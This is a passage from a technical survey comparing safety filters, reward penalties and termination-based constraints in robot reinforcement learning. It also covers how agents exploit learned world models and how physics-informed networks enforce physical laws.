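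All five tasks were part of the filter's training, so the experiment tests new robots but not new tasks. It also shows that a learned filter can fall far short of a hard limit. Even on familiar robots, the robot touched the obstacle at some point in two runs out of five, and the robots completed fewer tasks (23.7% instead of 32.2%). One pass through the network took 73 milliseconds, but the simulated controller needed a decision every 40 milliseconds, so a real robot would need a faster version.

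### When the model is wrong

The wall stays in the same place, but the stopping distance depends on the cart. A cart that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 20 m to stop from 10 m/s, twice as much as the original. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that programs that infer limits from safe demonstrations can fail to separate the obstacle from the stopping distance. An expert driver avoids hitting a tree, but also avoids every state from which a crash has become inevitable, so the program learns a larger region that depends on the expert's vehicle. That region is too small for a vehicle with weaker brakes and larger than necessary for one with stronger brakes.

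Limits transfer more easily to a new machine if it can practise under them. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) took limits learned from a simulated four-legged robot and used them to train two other agents, a simple moving point and a copy of the original robot with two legs disabled. Both reached expert-level performance. Each agent trained with its own body under the limits, so it could learn how early it had to turn or stop.

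A filter with a fixed model can't do this. Suppose the cart is moving at 10 m/s and its filter waits to brake until the last moment its model allows, 10 m from the wall. The table shows how fast the cart hits the wall if one thing is wrong.

| Error | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|
| The brakes deliver 4.5 m/s² instead of 5 | 3.2 m/s |
| Braking starts 0.1 seconds late | 3.2 m/s |
| The sensor overstates the distance by 0.5 m | 2.2 m/s |
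| All three | 4.8 m/s |

To allow for all three errors, the filter would have to brake from 12.6 m. A penalty-trained policy might happen to brake that early, for example because random actions during training made it cautious. But if it learned to brake as late as possible in a simulator with good brakes, it will hit the wall too. The policy uses no explicit model while it runs, but it trained in a simulator, which is also a model, and errors there affect it just as much.

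### Tests in unfamiliar surroundings

*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) compared agents with and without filters when the surroundings changed. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk to a goal on five maps with round obstacles. The researchers then tested it on three new maps, with more obstacles, narrower passages or different shapes. Collisions ended the episode for the agent without a filter, so training discouraged them. The table gives the percentage of tests that ended in a collision or fall, averaged over 500 tests per map.

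| Agent | Small change | Medium change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC without a filter | 66% | 79% | 83% |
| SAC with a filter for current clearance | 41% | 57% | 82% |
| SAC with a filter that simulates stopping | 1% | 25% | 33% |
| SAFTER | 1% | 11% | 39% |

The filter for current clearance has the same flaw as using the distance to the wall as a barrier function, because it doesn't check whether the robot still has room to stop. On the most unfamiliar map, it was no better than having no filter. The last two filters simulate four seconds of stopping before accepting a command, and they failed far less often. SAFTER makes the same check but finds the corrected command with a formula, which takes less computing time.

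Even these filters failed in a third or more of the tests on the hardest map. SAFTER's guarantee applies to a simplified robot that follows its commands exactly and corrects them continuously, but the simulated robot walks on legs and receives a new command ten times a second. A real robot using SAFTER reached the goal in 73% of 30 trials on one map and 77% of 30 on another. Without a filter, the agent reached the goal in 10% of trials on the first map and none on the second.

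The agent's success depended on how it trained with the filter as well as on the filter itself. SAFTER trains its policy using the chain rule to account for how the filter changes each request. When Cinun and Hu instead trained the policy as if every change in the request reached the robot unaltered, success on the hardest map fell from 61% to 6% with the same filter running.

An intervention penalty made the agents less robust. Removing it reduced the failure rate from 11% to 2% on the medium map and from 39% to 21% on the hardest, though 3% to 4% of runs then timed out. The penalty may have taught the agents routes that rarely triggered the filter on the training maps but worked poorly on new ones. A designer who adds an intervention penalty to speed up learning should also test the agent in unfamiliar surroundings.

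### Changes to the machine itself

A small change in mass can make a well-trained policy fail much more often. Kushwaha and Biron tested their quadrotors with altered mass, inertia and wind, without retraining. On the circle, the penalised agents failed in 8% of flights under normal conditions and 64% when the drone was 5% lighter. The top of the circle was exactly at the maximum permitted height, so a drone that flew slightly too high broke the limit. Agents that added learned corrections to a conventional controller failed in 43% of flights with the lighter drone. Conditions that pushed the drone down removed most of the failures, but none of the learning methods avoided failures in both directions.

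*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) tested a policy with and without a filter on a real humanoid robot. Although the policy had been trained with safety constraints, it broke limits 10.04 times per second on its own. Adding the filter, with no retraining, reduced this to 0.80 per second, which is still 48 violations a minute. On a robot arm, the same filter eliminated violations.

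Training under constraints can also transfer well. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained this way transferred directly from simulation to a real humanoid and a small drone, and the drone flew between waypoints without collisions. Penalties and constraints can therefore work on a new machine, but they do not reliably generalise better than filters.

Designers can prepare a policy for change by varying the simulator during training. The usual method, domain randomisation, draws a new mass or friction for each episode and trains for good results on average. Robust constrained reinforcement learning is stricter. It requires the policy to stay within budget for every machine in a chosen set:

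expected cost on machine p ≤ d, for every p in the set

Suppose a robot's cost is 10 on each of nine floors and 60 on a tenth, oily floor. Its average cost is 15, which meets a budget of 25, but it fails the robust version of the limit because its cost on the oily floor is over 25. If it can't tell which floor is oily, it may have to drive more slowly on all ten to pass. A filter designed for the weakest possible brakes can likewise slow a robot unnecessarily when its brakes are stronger.

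Neither method offers protection when the machine is outside the set of machines it covers. Kushwaha and Biron also trained agents with randomised mass, inertia and wind, but they varied the mass by at most 3%, less than in the tests with heavier or lighter drones.

These experiments do not show how the two approaches compare when friction, delay or sensor error changes. Cinun and Hu changed the obstacles, and Kushwaha and Biron changed the mass, inertia and wind, but neither team varied any of these three. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the effects of sensor noise or delay on their humanoid. The calculations for the cart show that such errors can make a filter fail, but they do not show whether a policy trained with penalties would do better.

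### When no action is permitted

When every action breaks the limit, a penalty can still rank them, but a filter that only separates permitted actions from forbidden ones has none to choose from. This happens to the cart if something pushes it to within 8 m of the wall while it is moving at 10 m/s. Projection then has no solution, and a program without a fallback may stop with an error or let the original request through.

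Noise can have the same effect. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a conventional filter that plans ahead with a model could not find a permitted plan when the noise was high. A learned filter had no violations in the same tests.

Sometimes a permitted action exists but the program fails to find it. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reduced Policy Optimization for Continuous Control with Hard Constraints*, study limits that require exact equality, such as keeping a tool on a curved surface. Penalties suit these limits poorly because a small error in the policy is enough to break them. Ding and colleagues correct the action in many small steps, each following a straight line along the surface.

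Straight steps along a curved limit drift off it, and longer steps drift further. On a circle with a radius of 1, one step of 0.1 ends about 0.005 outside the circle. A hundred steps of 0.001 cover the same distance and end only about 0.00005 outside, but they take a hundred times as many calculations. Ding and colleagues recommend steps below 0.001 for curved limits.

A common remedy is a separate fallback. The four-legged robots that Wu and colleagues trained for contests had a filter that tried a fixed number of times to find a safe action close to the requested one. If it failed, a learned safety policy took over.

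FAITH handles both cases with one network. For each request a, the network outputs an action u, and training minimises

‖u − a‖² + λ × max(0, Q(s, u) + δ)

Q is the worst harm that a second network predicts will follow from the action, and δ is a margin. A Q of zero or less means that the robot stays safe. If some actions are safe, a large weight λ leads to a safe action close to the requested one. If none are, the second term is positive for every action, and a large λ leads to the action with the least predicted harm. Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal filter of this kind gets within D²/λ of the least predicted harm, where D is the largest distance between two actions. For actions between −1 and 1, D is 2, so a weight of 400 brings the filter within 0.01.

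FAITH is therefore a filter with a penalty inside it, and the penalty's weight still matters. On the small test problem, cutting the maximum weight to a quarter reduced the share of safe runs from 100% to 0.01%. But this weight balances harm against changes to the requested action, not against the task reward, so a designer who doubles the task reward does not have to change the weight.

### How much harm FAITH prevented

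In the small test problem, an object had to stay within 1 unit of the centre of a line, although its reward was highest 2 units away. It could accelerate or brake by at most 1. If it started 0.9 units from the centre and was moving outwards at a speed of 1, it needed 0.5 units to stop, so it overshot the limit by at least 0.4. From about 350 of the 4,096 starting positions, the object could not avoid breaking the limit.

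From those starts, FAITH's average overshoot was 0.1499, the same as that of the best possible controller. An ordinary PPO agent with a penalty weight of 100 did equally well, so a heavy penalty can also handle unavoidable violations, at least on a problem this simple.

The harder test gave a simulated humanoid a push near a region that represented a person. The comparison filter used a simplified model that ignored the robot's momentum, and the researchers tried several settings for how early the filter intervened. The last column of the table covers only starts from which every controller entered the region.

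| Controller | Stayed outside the region | Task reward | Average deepest intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 21.5% | 123 | 0.253 |
| Simple filter, most cautious setting | 84.5% | 116 | 0.172 |
| Simple filter, least cautious setting | 60.1% | 116 | 0.166 |
| FAITH | 85.5% | 80 | 0.153 |

FAITH's lead over the cautious simple filter is less than one percentage point, too small to be sure of in 4,096 trials. Its intrusions were somewhat shallower, but their depth varied widely between trials. FAITH also earned much less task reward, because it made the robot fall away from the region when the robot could not stay both upright and outside. Zhang and colleagues did not count a fall as unsafe, since the limit was there to protect the person. The reward penalized contact forces, most heavily on the head and hands, so the robot learned to protect those parts as it fell.

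A real humanoid robot recovered its balance after a light push and fell away from the protected boxes after a strong one. These were demonstrations, with no failure rates reported. Because the filter relies on learned predictions, it has no formal guarantee.

### Caution and stalemate

A filter can also interfere with the task. When the humanoid walked near a protected region without being pushed, the simple filter's most cautious setting kept it safe in 99.95% of runs but reduced its reward from 2,428 to 2,094. The least cautious setting raised the reward to 2,373 but kept the humanoid safe in only 94.8% of runs.

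In the worst case, such as when the cart's goal is behind the wall, the agent keeps requesting forward motion and the filter keeps holding the cart back indefinitely. The *CrossSafe* robots were at risk of a similar loop. After each intervention, their planner replanned from the new position without accounting for the obstacle, so it could send the arm straight back toward it.

Training the agent with the filter in place gives it a chance to find another route. Without this training, the reward on Zhang and colleagues' simulated car task fell from 19.2 to 9.0. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) found a similar problem with limits that moved during the task. Its filter kept every action within the limits, but the policy performed much worse if it had not learned how the filter would change its movements.

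A filter can also push a robot that learned by imitation into situations that none of its demonstrations covered. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this with more varied demonstrations, which show the robot how to continue after the filter has moved it off its usual path.

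## What happens when the agent learns its own model of physics?

An agent can learn to predict physics instead of relying on equations or a simulator that engineers wrote. It does this with a world model, a network trained on records of many actions and their results to predict the next state from the current state and action. The agent can plan by using the model to predict the results of many action sequences and carrying out the sequence with the best predicted result. It can also train a policy on the model's predictions.

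But nothing forces the network's predictions to obey the laws of physics. Suppose the braking cart has only ever stopped from speeds of up to 6 m/s. For a stop from 10 m/s, its model might predict a distance of 8 m, although the brakes need 10 m. An agent trying to reach the wall quickly will start braking 8 m away and crash. If the model had predicted 12 m, the cart would only have arrived a little later. Optimisation favours errors like the 8 m prediction, because they make a plan look better than it is.

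### More planning, worse plans

The more plans the agent searches, the more it tends to overestimate the one that looks best. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the model misjudges the value of each by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking plan will seem about 2.5 better than it is. With 10,000 plans, the overestimate rises to about 3.9, even though the model is no less accurate.

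Tian, Wen and Li measured this in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026), using world models that other researchers had released. Their main planner, the cross-entropy method, ran for 30 rounds. In each round, it sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and sampled around those in the next. The team ran each round's plan in the simulator. In two tasks, Wall and TwoRoom, an agent had to get through a door between two rooms. In the third, Cube, a robot arm had to move a cube.

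| Task | Highest success rate in any round | After 30 rounds | After 30 rounds, actions clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 56% | 39% | 52% |
| Cube | 68% | 64% | 61% |
| TwoRoom | 80% | 77% | 70% |

The predicted cost kept falling as the plans got worse. On Wall, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and some final plans left the agent on the wrong side of the wall.

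The last column shows the effect of a hard limit that kept every action within the range of the training data. The limit raised the success rate on Wall but lowered it on the other two tasks. On Cube, only 3% of the planned actions had been outside that range, so most of the failures came from actions within the range, in combinations whose results the model predicted wrongly. A limit on individual actions cannot prevent those failures.

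A penalty worked better. Tian and colleagues trained a second network to infer the total action that would lead from one predicted state to the next. The planner penalizes a plan when this total differs from the planned one. The penalty raised the success rate on Wall from 39% to 76% and increased planning time by at most 3.1% across their tests. Correcting faulty position labels in the training data and fine-tuning the model achieved 82%, which means much of the problem on this task came from bad data.

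Exploitation was not universal. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some earlier point, and the other six lost at most 8%. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual rewards when an agent swung up a two-link pendulum. The paper suggests this was because the agent planned only a short way ahead, and because replanning at every step limits how far an error can grow.

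### When a model is exploitable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adapts Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking to learned physics. The reward stays the same, and the comparison is between the return in the model and the return in reality. A model is exploitable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J_model(π′) > J_model(π) and J_real(π′) < J_real(π)

If policies may change their behaviour over time, a model avoids this only if all policies rank in the same order under the model as they do in reality, apart from trivial cases in which every policy has the same value. The paper proves similar results for other large sets of policies.

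Skalse and colleagues showed that when an agent is limited to a short list of policies, there is always some imperfect reward that it cannot hack. The new paper corrects a small gap in that theorem and shows that the same conditions are not enough for models. A designer who restricts an agent to a few approved behaviours may therefore still be unable to find an imperfect model that ranks them safely. The paper instead tolerates small ranking mistakes and calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before larger ones become possible.

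### MOPO and MOReL

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) describes an early example of an agent exploiting a learned model. The agent trained inside a model of a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs, and it found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. A policy trained in such a model could get a perfect score there most of the time but do worse than random play in the actual game. Making the model's predictions more random made it harder to exploit, but too much randomness left the agent unable to learn.

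Two methods from 2020 instead discourage the agent from going where the model is likely to be wrong. They are for offline learning, in which the agent has a fixed set of recordings and cannot collect new data to correct its model. Both train an ensemble, several networks that learn from the same recordings but start from different random settings. The networks' predictions tend to match where there is plenty of data and differ elsewhere.

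Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract the estimated uncertainty u from the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Each network predicts a standard deviation along with the next state, and u is the largest of these standard deviations. The designer chooses the weight λ. Yu and colleagues prove that if u never underestimates the model's error, and λ is set to match, the penalised return in the model is never higher than the policy's true return, so training raises a guaranteed minimum for the true return. The standard deviations used in practice are not guaranteed to avoid underestimating the error.

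Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, measure uncertainty by the largest disagreement between any two networks' predictions:

disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

If disc is above a threshold, the simulated run moves to a state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where every step has a reward of −κ. Below the threshold, the reward does not change.

Suppose a shortcut gives an agent a reward of 10 but takes it through two steps where its model of physics is uncertain. Let λ be 3, the threshold 0.8, κ 1 and the discount factor 0.99, and suppose for simplicity that both methods measure the same uncertainty.

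| Uncertainty at each step | Loss under MOPO | Loss under MOReL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | about 100 |
| 2 | 12 | about 100 |

When the uncertainty is 1, an agent trained with MOPO takes the short cut, while one trained with MOReL avoids it. Yu and colleagues see this as a possible advantage of the penalty, because the agent can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. But if all the networks make the same mistake, the uncertainty may be as low as in the first row, and neither method will deter the agent from taking the short cut.

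MOReL's threshold works only through the reward, as ending an episode does. Although it resembles a hard limit, it does not block any actions once the trained policy controls a machine.

### What the scores measure

Both teams used D4RL, a collection of recordings from simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. On 12 sets of recordings of walking and running robots, MOPO averaged 36.7, compared with 23.5 for the same learning method without the penalty, and it did worse on only one set. In another test, MOPO learned from recordings of a simulated cheetah running and had to make it jump while running. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under the new task's reward and MOPO's policy scored 4,017, so the penalty did not confine the agent to what it had already seen.

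Kidambi and colleagues reported an average of 64.4 for MOReL on the D4RL walking and running tasks, but the gap of almost 28 points is not a fair measure of the difference between stopping and penalising. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that MOReL's scores came from a newer version of the recordings, with better behaviour in them. They also raised the average for a MOPO-style penalty from 34.2 to 65.2 on the older recordings by tuning the uncertainty measure, the weight, the number of networks and the length of the simulated runs for each dataset. The best weights ranged from 0.21 to 39, partly because the uncertainty measures had different scales. With the same configuration for every dataset and a weight that adjusted itself during training, like a multiplier, the average was 49.0.

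A later experiment casts doubt on what these scores measure. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the learned model with the actual simulator, so the agent had no model errors to exploit and the uncertainty penalties fell to zero. Performance collapsed on most tasks, although it should have improved. The score of MOBILE, a leading method of this kind, fell from 106.6 to 17.2 on one hopping task and from 115.2 to 7.7 on one walking task.

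The cause was the length of the simulated runs. To keep errors from building up, these methods simulate only a few steps from each recorded state. Training then updates the estimated value of each action from the next state s′ and the action a′ that the policy would take there:

value(s, a) ← r + γ × value(s′, a′)

Some states appear only at the end of a run. The program uses their estimated values to update the values of other states but never updates the estimates themselves, so an overestimate never gets corrected and spreads. The agent then heads for the overestimated states. In a small test problem, supplying correct values for 0.4% of the states fixed the failure completely.

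Sims and colleagues conclude that on D4RL, uncertainty penalties work mainly by accident. The states at the end of a run, whose values are overestimated, tend to be far from the recordings, where uncertainty is high, so the penalty also keeps the agent away from them. The predicted rewards support this explanation, since they stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones, but would have had to be around 100 million to explain the inflated values. The learned models for these tasks are very accurate, so exploitation of model errors may matter more on tasks with harder physics.

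*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) varies a penalty and a stopping threshold separately within one method. The agent trains on 100 models and adapts to whichever one fits its recent experience. When uncertainty passes the threshold, the simulated run ends with no penalty for stopping, and the program estimates the rest of the return. The table gives average scores on the 12 D4RL walking and running datasets.

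| What varied | Mildest setting | Second | Third | Strictest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight: 0, 0.2, 1 or 5 | 80.1 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Threshold: 100%, 99.9%, 99% or 90% | 80.1 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 22.5 |

A threshold of 90% stops the run as soon as uncertainty is higher than in 90% of the recorded data. Strict thresholds did the most harm because they shortened the runs. This made the agent rely more on estimated values, and those estimates became far too high. With the mildest threshold, runs often lasted hundreds of steps.

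No setting was best on every task. A penalty raised the score on one hopping dataset from 54.2 to 105.8, but even a weight of 0.04 cut the average on four maze tasks from 43.2 to 5.0. Without a penalty, the method also scored slightly lower on average than the best penalised method from other research, which reached 83.6 on the 12 datasets. The experiment does not test MOReL's version of stopping, which punishes the agent. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an intermediate version that gives the final state a reward of zero, which deters the agent only if it expects a positive reward from continuing.

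### A box that teleports

World models now predict video in addition to joint angles and speeds, and researchers train real robots' policies inside them. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid had to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. The policy learned to move the hand into a lifting pose, which made the box in the model jump into its grasp. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot, recorded what happened and retrained the model on the recordings, which corrected the error. With this method, the agent's own search reveals where the model needs more data, but the robot must be able to attempt the exploit safely.

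Training in an imperfect model can still be worthwhile. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trained policies inside a video model and improved their performance on real robots. A survey, *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), reports that the gains were larger than those from imitating demonstrations or training in a conventional simulator. The survey recommends judging a learned world by whether policies rank in the same order there as they do in reality, since convincing video can still be physically wrong.

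Uncertainty penalties are also still used. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty for training real robots. *HaWMPO* (2026) scores predicted video for invented physics and uses the score to reduce the effect of the invented physics on the policy.

### Building a law into the network

A designer can also build known physics into the model itself. Researchers have mostly tested this on networks that predict a physical system but do not control anything. The choice between penalties and hard limits also comes up here, but it applies to the network's predictions.

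Suppose a network has to predict the temperature T of a cup of coffee that starts at 90°C in a room at 20°C. The coffee cools at a rate proportional to the difference, so dT/dt = −k(T − 20). A physics-informed neural network usually treats this equation as a soft constraint, by adding a term to the training loss:

loss = error at the start + w × average error in the equation

A prediction of 20°C at all times satisfies the equation perfectly, because coffee at room temperature does not cool. Its only error is at the start. If w is large, training may settle near this useless answer. To make the starting temperature a hard constraint, the designer can write the prediction as

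T(t) = 90 + t × N(t)

where N is the network's output. Whatever N is, the prediction at t = 0 is 90°C. The later temperatures can still be wrong.

*Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues, 2021) found that networks with soft constraints did well on simple problems but could fail on slightly harder ones involving convection, reaction and diffusion. The networks could represent the right answers, but the penalty for violating the physical equations made the loss so hard to minimise that training did not find them.

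Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2022) replaced the weighted sum with constrained optimisation and reported errors several orders of magnitude smaller on benchmark problems. *FP64 is All You Need* (2025) attributes the failures to stopping training too early and using arithmetic that is not precise enough. In the failures it describes, the error in the equation is close to zero but the solution is far from the true one, as in the cold coffee example.

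### Obeying a law and being right

Obeying physics is different from predicting well. Suppose 10 kg of water a second flows into a pipe that splits into three branches. The true flows are 6, 2 and 2, but a network trained with a soft constraint predicts 5, 3 and 3, which add up to 11 instead of 10. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) describes two ways to enforce such a conservation law exactly. Projection moves the prediction to the nearest one that obeys the law, while predict-and-complete has the network predict some of the values and calculates the rest from the law.

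| Method | Predicted flows | Total | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft constraint | 5, 3, 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Projection | 4.67, 2.67, 2.67 | 10 | 2.67 |
| Predict-and-complete | 5, 3, 2 | 10 | 2 |

Both hard methods satisfy the law exactly, but neither prediction is right. For a linear law like this one, projection cannot increase the total squared error, because the true flows obey the law too. Predict-and-complete can increase it, and would raise it from 1 to 2 if the true flows were 4, 3 and 3.

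Small violations of physical laws can add up when each prediction feeds into the next. If a model loses 1% of the water at every step, only about 37% is left after 100 steps. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* (2024) describes soft constraints as unsuitable for some applications because they still allow physically inconsistent results. In climate modelling, Beucler and colleagues reported in 2021 that networks with conservation laws built in satisfied those laws to within machine precision and predicted no less accurately than networks without them.

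A built-in law does not guarantee accuracy outside the training range. If the network was trained only on flows of up to 10 kg a second and the inflow rises to 20, the law still makes the outputs add up to 20, but the split might be wrong, such as 20, 0 and 0. A soft constraint does not ensure even the right total, because training applied it only to the conditions the designer sampled. A hard constraint can help a network learn from little data by ruling out some wrong answers, but it does not determine which of the remaining answers is right.

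### From predicting to planning

An agent that plans with a learned physics model will choose actions that trigger a rare error in the model if the error makes its plan look better. The same error may never matter in a network that only predicts the flow through a pipe, because the network does not choose the inflow. Low average error on recorded data is therefore weaker evidence that a model is reliable when an agent will plan with it.

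Engineers meet this problem when they use physics-informed networks for design. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a common method that adds the design goal to the network's loss, so that training minimises

error in the physics + λ × cost of the design

Suppose λ, the weight on the physics penalty, is 1. A design that obeys the physics and costs 5 has a total of 5. If violating the physics by 1 makes the cost appear to be 3, the total is 4, and training will favor the impossible design. According to the survey, the cost and the physics penalty often conflict, and in 2021 Lu Lu and others proposed hPINN, a method with hard constraints, to deal with this.

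A law built into the model prevents only the exploits that break that law. The humanoid's box had the same mass before and after it jumped into the robot's hand, so a model that conserved mass exactly could still have predicted the jump. A law that objects move only when a force acts on them would have ruled out the jump, but the model could still have predicted too much friction between the fingers and the handle. The policy could then have learned a grip too weak to hold a real box.

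The same problem affects a safety filter that relies on the agent's own model. If the cart's model predicts a stopping distance of 8 m, the planner will propose braking 8 m from the wall, and a filter that checks the plan with the same model will approve it. A filter with its own cautious braking estimate would intervene early enough, whatever the learned model predicted.

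## How do working robots and industrial systems divide the job?

The policy of a walking robot typically sends each joint a target angle about 50 times a second. A conventional controller below it calculates the torque needed to reach that angle, hundreds or thousands of times a second. A designer can therefore penalize violations of physical limits in the reward or block them in the layers between the policy and the motors, and most of these robots do some of both.

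### Sixteen reward terms for Spot

*High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (Miller, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained with a 16-term reward to control Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. Three terms cover moving at the commanded speed, and eight cover walking style, such as how hard the feet land and whether they slip. The other five penalise torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, sudden changes of command and unusual joint angles.

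The torque penalty encourages gentle movement, while a cap in the simulator limits how much torque the motors can deliver. In early tests on the real Spot robot, the motors had delivered less torque than expected, so the researchers adjusted the simulated joint friction and torque limits until the simulated movements matched the recorded ones. After retraining, Spot ran at over 5.2 m/s, more than three times the top speed of its standard controller.

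Penalties like these can be hard to balance. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) compares several ways of teaching a humanoid to stand up. Its new method learns the task first and adds restrictions in a second stage. A method that ignored torque and control limits succeeded about as often, but its movements were too unstable to try safely on the real robot. Training under strict restrictions from the start failed to teach the task at all.

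A penalty can also fail to keep a robot within a limit that its hardware enforces abruptly. *Learning coordinated badminton skills for legged manipulators* (Ma, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) describes training a four-legged robot with an arm to play badminton against people. An 8-amp fuse protected the arm's power supply. Penalizing excess current did not work well enough, so the researchers made current a constraint in training and kept torque and joint speed as penalties in the reward. In hardware tests, the arm stayed within its current limit and swung the racket at up to 12 m/s.

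### Cutting off future reward

Constraints as Terminations, the graded method that Chane-Sane and colleagues developed, replaces many of the penalties with a loss of future reward. At each step, the program calculates a termination probability δ:

δ = max over limits i of pᵢ × min(1, excessᵢ / largest recent excessᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the highest probability that limit i can produce. The agent then maximises

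E[(1 − δ₀)r₀ + γ(1 − δ₀)(1 − δ₁)r₁ + γ²(1 − δ₀)(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)r₂ + …]

If δ is 0.1 on ten steps in a row, only about 35% of the later reward is left.

This solves one problem with fixed penalties, which can become too small if the task reward is doubled. Here, doubling the reward also doubles what the agent loses by breaking a limit. But the agent can still come out ahead by breaking one. If it expects another 20 points of reward, a slight violation with δ = 0.01 reduces that by about 0.2, so a shortcut that adds 0.3 still leaves it with a net gain. An agent with little reward left to earn also loses little by breaking a limit.

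Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the method on a real Solo-12 robot, whose motors should not exceed 3 newton-metres of torque. The robot had to climb stairs forwards and sideways, walk on a slope and climb onto a platform about as high as its body. The table covers 160 attempts for each version.

| Version | Obstacles crossed | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed target in the reward | 79.4% | 0.5% |
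| Speed target treated as another limit | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Walking-style limits active on all terrain | 34.4% | 3.7% |

The style limits included keeping the body level, which is sensible on flat ground but prevents a robot from tilting to climb. Applying these limits everywhere made the robot less successful and overloaded its motors more often. In all three versions the torque sometimes exceeded 3 newton-metres, so the robot was limiting torque through what it had learned, not through a clip at that value.

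Termination is also useful for limits that a simulator cannot impose directly. Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues (2025) note in *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* that a simulator can cap a motor's torque but not the force between a foot and the ground. They used terminations to limit that force while a policy learned to imitate recorded movements. A second policy, trained without the force limit, then learned to direct the first towards a target, and the movements still respected the limit.

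### When a violation cancels the other penalties

Many designers combine terminations with ordinary penalties for things like power use. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, found a flaw in this combination. Let r⁺ be the task reward, ψ the power used and λ the weight of the power penalty. The agent receives

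(1 − δ)(r⁺ − λψ) = (1 − δ)r⁺ − (1 − δ)λψ

The factor 1 − δ shrinks the power penalty along with the task reward, and the penalty disappears as δ approaches 1. A joint that exceeds its torque limit usually uses a lot of power too, so the factor tends to shrink the penalty most when the agent is using the most power.

Their solution is to make every reward term zero or positive. Instead of losing reward for using power, the agent earns a bonus for saving it:

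bonus = w × exp(−ψ/μ)

The designer chooses the size of the bonus, w, and the scale, μ. Suppose a step earns 1 for the task and uses 3 units of power, and λ, w and μ are all 1.

| Termination probability | Reward with a power penalty | Reward with a power-saving bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | 1.05 |
| 0.25 | −1.50 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the penalty, the agent's score improves as the violation gets worse. The agent can also escape future negative rewards, like one that crashes early to avoid a penalty for each step. With the bonus, a violation always lowers the score or leaves it at zero. The bonus also vanishes when δ is 1, so the agent still has no immediate reason to save power during the worst violations, but it no longer has a reason to cause them.

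Some earlier designs avoided negative totals without this analysis. *SoloParkour* (2024) added 0.5 to the reward at every step and raised any remaining negative total to zero. This removes the incentive to break a limit, but once the total reaches zero, a worse movement does not lower the reward any further at that step.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues tested their design on a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, in lunar gravity. The robot had to move its gripper to a target up to 2.5 metres away. A collision, a fall or an excessive foot impact cut off all future reward, while other violations had a termination probability of at most 25%. The table shows how much of the time the robot broke some of these other limits when trained with and without them.

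| Limit | Trained with the limits | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Leg joint speed | 0% | 4.89% |
| Body speed | 11.58% | 22.66% |
| Distance from normal leg posture | 6.45% | 38.60% |

In 5,000 ten-second runs, the robot trained with the limits had no collisions, falls or excessive impacts. It often broke the 0.25 m/s speed limit because covering 2.5 metres at that speed takes the full ten seconds, leaving no time to start, stop or position the arm.

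These results support using termination limits, but they don't show how much the positive rewards helped, because the researchers did not train a comparison policy with ordinary penalties. The flaw's effect probably depends on how large the penalties are.

Another weakness of the formula is that δ depends only on the worst violation, so a robot that is already far over its torque limit can slightly exceed its speed limit without increasing δ. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adds up the violations and multiplies future reward by exp(−λ × total violation), so every additional violation reduces future reward. It uses this rule to teach simulated human bodies to walk within limits on joint torque and foot force.

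### Sudden and gradual cut-offs

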